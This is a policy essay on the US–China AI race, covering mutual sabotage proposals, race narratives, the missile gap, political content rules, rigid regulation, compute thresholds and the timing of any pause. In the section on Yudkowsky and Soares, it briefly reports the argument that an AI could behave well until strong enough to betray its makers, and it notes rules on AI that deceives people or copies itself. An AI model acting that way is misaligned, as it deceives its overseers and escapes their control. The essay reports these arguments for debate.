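The second premise requires the most of political leaders, who would have to recognise the danger in time and then accept the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that a possible American superintelligence was less dangerous than a strike on an American data centre. If the Americans expected this, China's threat to strike would not deter them.

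Wildeford and Delaney also compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence:

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | A dash for superintelligence | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A clear line** | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vaguer threats can deter too |
| **Warning** | The target can see missiles coming | A state may hide a project, or rivals may misjudge it | Inspections and other checks can make projects visible |
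| **A response that works** | Retaliation is very likely to succeed | The state can rebuild or train elsewhere | Guarding against sabotage would still slow the state down |
| **Shared understanding** | Both sides know what would follow | Most people see training AI as legitimate | Norms will change as governments grasp the stakes |

Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison is partly misplaced, because MAIM relies on disrupting a project beforehand rather than retaliating afterwards. Such disruption can work even if the victim never learns who did it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* uses general conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and still concludes that the current proposal does not meet them.

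The most serious objection is that the threats could start the war they are supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race for superintelligence would tempt states to attack one another anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would make such attacks less likely. Aschenbrenner lends some support to their reply, since he expects states to have strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gains a permanent lead. The two-year lead he prefers would give a rival the most reason to strike.

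The reply is weaker if sabotage stops working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a future in which AI helps developers fix their security flaws, so that spies and hackers can no longer do much damage, leaving only missile strikes. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence there. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow safe range, in which security is strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the systems but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. The lockdown Aschenbrenner recommends would move American projects out of that range.

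Deterrence may also work only for a time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train dangerous systems without enormous data centres, which would leave saboteurs with fewer targets. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Whether states would use those years to build one is as uncertain as whether a leader would use its lead to work on safety.

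## The view that belief and ideology create the race and distort its rules

Aschenbrenner's case for a national lead assumes that China will make an all-out effort whatever the United States does. Some researchers think that assumptions like this can help to cause the race they describe. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that a real race could reward developers for cutting corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, and that talk of a race can push people towards the same conduct before any race exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought some of the competition was already real, since companies were trying to hire from the same small pool of AI specialists and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

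Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a weapon. But he warns that a country that believes it is in a race could still skimp on testing and field a system that causes an accident or an unintended escalation.

### How a claim can produce its own evidence

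The process has four steps. The examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article that draws on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh:

1. **Somebody claims that the rival is sprinting.** In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
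2. **The government acts on such claims.** In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.
3. **The rival reacts.** It sees an attempt to hold it back, so it spends more on its own chips and models.
4. **The reaction becomes proof.** People who said that the rival was racing can now point to its spending.

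Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They also describe how a sprint can speed up a rival that isn't afraid. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret but showed everyone that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's safety order. If Arbel and Tokson are right, the American sprint caused part of what Sacks took as evidence of a Chinese one.

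Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is determined to race. A determined China would speed up whatever the United States did. A cautious China would speed up with a probability of 90 percent if the United States raced, and 10 percent if it held back. If the United States races and China speeds up, the official should raise the estimate only to 53 percent, because a cautious China would probably have sped up too. An official who forgets that American conduct affects China will use the 10 percent figure instead and arrive at 91 percent. To learn much about China's intentions, the United States would have to hold back and see what happened, which few governments would want to do if they feared a decisive defeat.

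The harm a false claim can do depends on the game. In the earlier assurance game, a speech that lowered each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 70 to 60 percent could start a race that neither wanted. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same speech would matter only if it changed what each side expected to gain by winning.

### Has it happened yet?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling. The same year, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They argue that American companies are racing each other and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

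The evidence for the first two steps is good. Transformer describes companies that cited the race when asking for military contracts, data centres and weaker regulation. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in support of every proposal. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Some of the people making these arguments surely believed them, and a claim can be true even if someone profits from it.

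Evidence for the third step is harder to find. If China is still not racing to AGI after eight years of American talk of a race and three years of chip controls, the prophecy has not yet fulfilled itself in Beijing. The best sign of an effect there is an anecdote from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, where a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Beijing has stated a cautious interest in AGI, but nobody has shown that American policy caused that interest.

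Other researchers think changing the language would achieve little. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, attribute the deadlock to the political economy of AI. The United States hosts most of the largest companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from an international agreement. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Both obstacles would remain if every official stopped using the word "race". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* reports that advocates of racing go further and usually say China would race whatever the United States did.

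*AI as a Trojan horse race* argues that even if many people are building AI quickly, it may not be in their interest to do so, because people can act as if they are in a tournament that does not exist. This matters for governance because a rival that races by mistake might stop if shown the mistake, but one with good reasons to race would not.

### The missile gap

The American missile build-up that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe began with a mistaken belief about a rival. After Sputnik in 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". He was bluffing, but American officials had little means of checking, and they feared a surprise attack. One National Intelligence Estimate warned that Soviet missiles could severely damage most American bomber bases by about mid-1961 under the fastest of three possible Soviet programmes.

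John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles, a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 spy flights that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he would not reveal the flights. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records how far US intelligence agencies disagreed in 1960 about the Soviet missile force. A year later the CIA doubted its own figure, and in September 1961 a secret estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), sharply cut the number of missiles the Soviets were thought to have.

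| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch |
|---|---|
| **August 1958** | Perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| **1960** | By mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| **June 1961** | 50 to 100 |
| **September 1961** | 10 to 25, with the Air Force dissenting at about 50 |
| **Later historical count** | 4 |

The missile gap was in America's favour, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said so within weeks of taking office, after looking at satellite photographs. The American build-up went ahead anyway. In a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara explained that planners had prepared for the force the Soviets were able to build because they could not rule out that the Soviets would build it. He said that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a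 reaction to the American one.

The dates support that last claim only for the later 1960s. The Soviets had between 105 and 120 launchers in operation by October 1963, according to an estimate published by the Office of the Historian, and they had begun work on all 18 of their missile complexes before December 1961. The September 1961 estimate dates the start of their second generation of missiles to about 1958. Most of the growth up to 1963 therefore came from plans that Kennedy's programme did not cause. In March 1963, American analysts still saw no Soviet attempt to match the United States in numbers, although they thought the Soviets were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

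A false belief clearly helped start an American build-up, which probably contributed to a Soviet one several years later. A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct, because satellites could photograph Soviet launchers, but no photograph can show how close a laboratory is to AGI.

### A test for doctrine

The Air Force general Curtis LeMay argued that the missing missiles were in places the U-2 had not photographed. His argument had some basis, since even in September 1961 the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the likeliest areas. It would have become doctrine if he had kept making it once there were no likely places left.

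People have to say in advance what finding would change their minds, because almost anyone can explain away a result afterwards. This test applies only to beliefs about facts. Someone who opposes state power on principle, and accepts the consequences, has made no prediction that could be proved wrong.

**A national race must be won whatever the risks.** Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* sets out the reasoning before questioning it. On this view, the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible and keep chips from China. A safety failure might be repairable, but a permanent defeat would not be. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes debate over whether speed might even be safer, because the most dangerous time could be the uncertain period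 before anyone has AGI. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, applied the reasoning to military AI when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Holders of this view reply that they are judging evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) tests that reply by breaking the argument for deregulation into three assumptions: that a lead gained by speed will last, that regulation slows developers considerably, and that the country ends up safer without regulation. He thinks all three are false. He disputes the first by citing a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

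A supporter of racing can read the same figure as a reason to hurry, and Sacks read R1 that way. Both readings are coherent, so the figure alone cannot show which is right. It would help to state in advance how large or how durable a lead would justify slowing down, but Qian could not find such a statement in Washington.

The change of American administration in 2025 offers a better test. Biden's officials believed in a race largely because they thought AGI might come soon and give the winner lasting dominance. Some of Trump's officials rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The new administration still saw a race, but winning it now meant persuading the world to use American technology. Officials who believed in the race because of the evidence should have become less sure of it once they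 rejected a main premise. Trump's team could fairly answer that it had a different argument, about markets and standards, but that argument does not justify doing whatever it takes to win, since a country that loses customers can win them back.

**Government should not restrain technology.** A columnist for Daily Friend, a South African website, thinks the greatest danger of AI is what governments will do to protect people from it. Supporters of this view could make a good case by arguing that officials understand new systems less well than the engineers who build them, and that officials hear about accidents but not about the cures that rules delay. They could add that governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, and that courts can make companies pay for harm their products do. They can also say that they learned this view from decades of failed regulation in other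 industries.

If the argument for giving developers more freedom is right, companies facing liability should take enough care without being told to, and their mistakes should be small enough to correct afterwards. A disaster that a company could foresee and a safety test would have prevented would be evidence against the argument, as would a finding that developers under strict rules had fewer serious failures and innovated just as fast. Someone who took such a disaster only as proof that developers needed more freedom would be treating the argument as a doctrine that evidence can't count against.

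President Trump has stated the refusal in very general terms. In September 2026, Axios reported that he had rejected guardrails for AI and said that the only one it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month, according to CBS News and Associated Press, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. He did not say in any of these statements what finding would make him slow AI development, although relying on his judgement is not a rigid policy, since a president can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature can. His conduct has been a little less absolute, as he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies on the day he made the vow.

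**Advanced AI must never be built.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't specify or check what goals their AI systems end up with, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat any attempt to stop it, leaving no second try. They apply this argument to anything like current methods and understanding, so they want a ban until somebody has a much better science of AI. Many of their supporters would drop the word "never".

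That condition answers the test, but it is demanding. Bad behaviour by today's models counts as confirmation, while good behaviour hardly counts as evidence against the view, because a system that intended to betray its makers would also behave well until it was strong enough to win. This asymmetry may be correct, since some dangers do stay hidden until it is too late. But it means that almost no safety test now available could weaken the case for a ban. Supporters of a ban could make their position easier to check by naming intermediate results that would weaken it.

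El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes the book's factual claims that AI will rapidly improve itself, become superintelligent and then turn out to have lethal goals. The first step is the easiest to observe. If AI systems took over most AI research, faster progress would weaken El Louadi's case, while no speed-up would weaken the case for a ban. His article dates from November 2025, and evidence on this point quickly goes out of date.

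### Rules on political content

Some rules have an ideological purpose written into them. China and the United States both check AI models for political content, though in very different ways:

| | China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | US order on "woke" AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies selling large language models to federal agencies |
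| **What the rule requires** | Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to subvert state power | Models must be truthful and must not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) |
| **How officials check** | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | Contract terms and information from the seller |
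| **What a violation can cost** | The right to offer the service | The contract, and the cost of replacing the model |

The Chinese measures took effect in August 2023, and companies still register their chatbots under them. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but exempt systems that developers do not offer to the public. A technical standard of February 2024 added tests. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. Supporters say that such rules protect social stability and the public while letting the industry grow.

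Trump signed the American order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. Its supporters argue that taxpayers should not buy models that distort facts for a political cause. The order's examples of distortion include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The order does not restrict what private customers buy. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. A company can comply largely by disclosing how it instructs and tests its model.

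The test for doctrine gives different results for the two rules. No measurement could show that core socialist values are mistaken, because the Communist Party decides what they are. The American demand for truthfulness is open to evidence, since anyone can check whether a model gets history right, but the demand for neutrality is less so. The order singles out DEI and names no conservative dogma, so a good test of neutrality would be whether an agency ever rejects a model for leaning to the right.

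In the United States, political checks on AI exist alongside some work on catastrophic risks, and the order of events suggests that the checks did not crowd out such work. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its safety reporting requirements, in January 2025 out of a general dislike of regulation, six months before he signed the order on "woke" AI. The AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the "woke" AI order, called for federal safety frameworks to drop references to diversity, misinformation and climate change, as Arbel and Tokson note. It also called for government tests of whether frontier models could help people make biological weapons.

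In China the imbalance is greater. Under the 2024 standard, providers should also pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but there is no pass mark for these dangers. A Chinese company that wants to release a chatbot therefore has to prepare for a precise political test but gets only general advice about catastrophic risks. Few Chinese developers publish safety results. Political testing may have displaced work on catastrophic risks, but a simpler explanation is that nobody required developers to publish.

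Official Chinese interest in severe risks has grown since the content rules came in. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to a 2024 party resolution that proposed an AI security oversight system, and to a national AI safety association founded in February 2025. The content rules may even help regulators manage severe risks, because they created a registry of models and a routine for testing them before release. Regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to that routine, but would also have to extend it to the internal systems that the 2023 measures leave out.

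## The view that rigid rules are the greater danger

An early rule can help later regulators, as China's registry of models might, but it can also make better rules harder to adopt. Dean Ball, lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that his big concern was locking society into a "suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the world people want to avoid.

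Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent and takes the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. He still opposes large early rules because nobody yet knows what kind of industry AI will be. Its companies might sell a cheap, standard product, as electric utilities do, or they might dominate their market as Standard Oil once did. Legislators who fear misuse might make it very hard to publish open models, which anyone can download and run. If the greater danger turns out to be a few companies with enormous power, the law will have removed one of the main checks on them. Ball admits that open models could turn out to be terrible instead, and he sees that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

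Ball gives a smaller example from his time in government. Freedom of information laws let the public request official records, and an official's questions to a chatbot may count as records. According to Ball, young officials therefore ask their questions on personal accounts, which hides some of the work the laws were meant to make public.

The economist Robin Hanson worries more about rules that expand to cover more and more computing. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. A regulator that wanted to control every system of a given power might start with a handful of companies, but would soon have to watch thousands of organisations and then ordinary computers. Since no clear line separates AI from other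 software, Hanson sees a risk that the regulator would end up regulating most computing. However, his estimate is for using AI, while building a new frontier system is still very expensive. A regulator that watched only the most powerful systems would have far fewer to follow, at least until its limits slowed their development and other developers caught up.

Hanson also thinks "pause" is a misleading word, because he sees little reason to expect quick breakthroughs in controlling AI, and regulators could go on expressing concern for a very long time. People mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so a ban would prevent the learning that might justify lifting it. One reader replied that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes, which developers could avoid by taking the time to apply what they already know. That is a good argument for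 a short pause but a weaker one for a long pause. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so the case for a rule depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and how long the rule would outlast its usefulness.

### What an overlong pause would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and people alive now have roughly 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Even a 3 percent chance of that outcome, with immediate death otherwise, is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Few people would take such a bet, and Bostrom notes that few would accept even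 a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

Waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk faster than people die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if somebody launched superintelligence today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best delay in years is

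*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If safety work halves the risk every year, the model gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay | Longest delay that is still better than launching today |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 7 months | 1.2 years |
| **20%** | 2.6 years | 9 years |
| **50%** | 3.9 years | 29 years |

For someone who puts the risk at 20 percent, a pause planned for two or three years would do more harm than no pause if officials let it run for ten. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept a pause of almost three decades before judging it worse than no pause. So people who agree about how slowly governments revise rules can still disagree about whether rigidity is worse than haste.

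This calculation counts only the years of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which could justify much longer waits. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he leaves out future generations and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent".

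Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would develop the technology quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could test the actual system. If governments paused too early, people might decide that pausing was pointless and refuse to do it later, when it would help. He also prefers a policy that responds to test results over a fixed launch date, though he adds that this works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

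A pause could also last forever without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". Competition usually prevents an endless pause, because a leading company that pauses alone will resume when a rival catches up. A strictly enforced international ban would remove that pressure, so it could be both the most effective way to stop the race and the hardest pause to end.

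### How a rule goes rigid

Legislators can seldom measure a danger directly, so they regulate something measurable that usually accompanies it. That measure can stop indicating the danger as technology changes or people adapt to the rule. Ball gives an example from biosecurity. If companies that make DNA to order have to screen every sequence longer than 50 letters, a buyer can avoid screening by ordering 49-letter pieces from several companies and joining them.

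Changing a rule is slow even when everyone can see the problem. Ball describes US agencies that had money left over after cutting staff in 2025 but could not spend it on AI, because Congress had set it aside for other purposes and AI spending had to come from the IT budget. Legislators may also hesitate to correct one number in a law because their opponents could use the chance to rewrite the rest.

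By then some people have a stake in the rule. Auditors and consultants earn their living from it, and a company that has spent $50 million on compliance would lose an advantage if newcomers no longer had to do the same. This can happen even if incumbents don't write rules for their own benefit, because a company may fight a rule when it is new and still defend it ten years later.

Officials also take more blame for accidents than for benefits that never arrive. Suppose an AI system for diagnosing illness would save 200 lives in its first year, but has a 5 percent chance of a fault that would kill 100 people. Approving it now would save a net 195 lives on average. But an official who approves it runs a 5 percent risk of a public inquiry, while one who asks for another year of testing runs almost no risk, because nobody can name the 200 people who died waiting. Where politicians treat AI as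 a national race, officials may instead feel pressure to approve systems, since politicians can blame them for helping a rival to win.

### What compute thresholds caught and missed

Rules based on training computation show how a proxy can drift from what it is meant to measure. When legislators chose this measure, developers had been making models more capable mainly by training them with more data and computation. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this pattern let regulators roughly predict a model's abilities from what went into it and concentrate on a few large companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can estimate computation before training starts, while test results come only afterwards and the number of users is known later still. A law that requires precautions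 during training can therefore use computation as its trigger, but not test results or user numbers.

California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest models to test and secure them, among other precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The EU AI Act, which became law the same year, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents.

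| | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Main trigger** | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| **Another way to cover a model** | Further training of a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | A decision by the European Commission that the model is comparably capable |
| **Who could change the number** | A state agency, from 2027 | The European Commission |
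| **What the trigger caught** | Probably no model available when legislators wrote the bill | GPT-4 and similar models |
| **A model it missed** | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | DeepSeek's R1 |

SB 1047's supporters meant it to apply only to future models. Safe Secure AI's campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* describes the bill's targets as "substantially more powerful than any model that exists today". But larger training runs accounted for only part of the next big improvement. OpenAI's o1, released in the month of the veto, works through a problem in writing before it answers.

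Such a model gets better results partly by doing more computation each time somebody uses it. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number used in a given step) for every token, or piece of a word, it writes. A model with 37 billion active parameters therefore needs about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations to write a short answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 40 times as many. None of these operations count toward the training computation that the law measures.

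R1 is the clearest example of a capable model that the thresholds miss. DeepSeek built it from a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was around 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that turned this model into a reasoning model probably left it well below both thresholds, yet R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming.

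Caputo thinks the EU's compute threshold could cover reasoning models only if regulators stretched the Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" quite far. This is too pessimistic about the extra training behind a reasoning model, which should count because a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act includes fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data before deployment. Computation during use does not count. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, and independent scientists can alert it to one, but Caputo expects officials with limited staff to rely heavily on the threshold.

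Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold also catches too much over time, because small firms that are not near the frontier will cross it as computation gets cheaper. SB 1047's cost test would have protected many of them, but it would also have weakened the law by letting developers use more computation before it applied. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and the price halves, a developer can use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applies. If better methods meanwhile cut the computation needed for a dangerous system to 10²⁵ operations, the trigger will be 20 times too high. Ball would instead regulate the companies at the frontier, including their internal models and safety practices.

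The thresholds still have some use because the largest developers have kept increasing their training computation. Outside estimates suggest that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The rules work best for companies that regulators already know about and worst for an efficient follower such as DeepSeek. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if governments use training computation at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

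### The EU moves its own deadline

Another part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The duties for many of these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet them by relying on detailed technical standards, but the standards bodies had not finished them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

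The original deadline was rigid because legislators had fixed it before they knew when the standards would be ready, and only a new law could move it. Passing that law took eight months, which was quick for the EU, but companies spent most of that time unsure which date to prepare for. The Commission had suggested linking the start of the duties to the completion of the standards and setting a latest possible date. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the same problem could return in December 2027.

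The delay postponed the deadline but did not fix the problem behind it. Job applicants and borrowers must also wait at least 16 more months for protection, although nobody had found that the software had become safer. Companies that prepared on time spent money that slower competitors could put off spending. If they expect another delay, they have less reason to prepare next time. When officials relax rules at the last minute, competitors may stop trusting one another to comply.

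### How American nuclear power stalled

The history of other technologies suggests that stopping AI for decades might take much less than a world police force, which people who disagree about AI often assume would be necessary. Opposition from scientists and activists has kept outdoor experiments in cooling the planet rare, although most countries have no law against them. Rules on medical research make it unusual for scientists to deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. New technologies often come from a few places with the right skills and investors. If regulation ruins the work there, the investors and engineers may go into another industry instead of moving the work elsewhere.

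American nuclear power is the best-known example. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply more than half of US electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in 1975. Work began on the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina in 1978. The next US reactor to be started and later completed was Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which was built between 2013 and 2023.

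Those who blame regulation point out that the NRC kept adding requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and do it again. Utilities that could not build nuclear plants often burned coal, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Nobody held the NRC responsible for those deaths. Congress finally told the agency in 2024 to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

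Others give more weight to economics. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 turned many Americans against nuclear power. High interest rates also made delays more expensive. After a three-year delay, a utility that had borrowed $1 billion would owe about $1.12 billion at 4 percent interest, but $1.40 billion at 12 percent. Since a new safety rule may cause the delay and interest rates determine how much it costs, their effects are hard to separate.

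Vogtle makes regulation look less important. Its owners used a simplified procedure that required only one licence to build and operate each reactor, and they had the licences by 2012. The project still finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of problems with construction and a new design. Those who blame regulation can answer that the industry had lost its experienced builders after starting almost no reactors in 30 years. If they are right, the damage from strict rules can outlast the rules. But France also regulated nuclear safety, and its state-owned utility still built more than 50 reactors to a few standard designs.

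The NRC's rules changed often, but they became rigid because most of the changes went in one direction. This especially harmed plants that took a decade to build, because a new requirement could arrive halfway through construction. Developers train an AI model in months, so they can adapt the next model to a new rule more cheaply than a utility can rebuild a reactor.

### Waiting can also lock things in

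Ball's point that early choices last is also an argument against delay. While governments wait, developers settle on designs and customers build businesses around them, and both groups then have reasons to resist change. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from the internet, where early technical and political choices shaped what was built on it later. Its designers paid little attention to security, and engineers have spent decades trying to add it.

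Governments also need time to learn how to regulate. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments that start only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They want governments to hire experts, gain experience in testing models, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report on their systems, while avoiding heavy restrictions for now. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Hanson's warning about agencies that expand their scope still applies, because an agency with staff and legal powers may look for reasons to use them.

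Ball is closer to this position than his reputation suggests. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after reasoning models had impressed him. SB 53, which Newsom signed five days after the interview with Wiblin, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Ball's change of mind in response to new evidence shows that his view of rules is a judgement rather than a doctrine.

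Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. They also warn against leaving too much to the companies. A New York City law on hiring software let employers decide whether it applied to them, and few published the audits it required. Winter and Bullock would put definitions in regulations, which officials can revise faster than a statute.

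SB 1047 and the AI Act both gave officials the power to change the threshold without a new law, so critics exaggerate if they describe either threshold as permanent. This power makes the rules faster to update, but officials remain just as afraid of blame. If they have to explain only the accidents they failed to prevent, they will probably do as the NRC did and tighten the rules far more often than they relax them.

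## Do competing developers give up safety for speed?

Every rule for AI developers has drawbacks, and a main reason to accept those drawbacks is the belief that, without rules, competitors will cut safety to go faster. This belief is an assumption in race models. Researchers have tested people and language models in a simulated race, and in 2026 the leading companies had to decide publicly whether to slow down.

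### People in a two-player race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company in a race against another volunteer's. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

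Unsafe also paid more in each round. But a winner who had chosen it could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

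A small amount of unsafe play could therefore raise a player's expected score considerably. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, two players who always played safe would each get 59 points. If one of them played unsafe just once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 points, after allowing for a 10 percent chance of a setback. A player who was unsafe in every round against a safe rival could expect only about 12.

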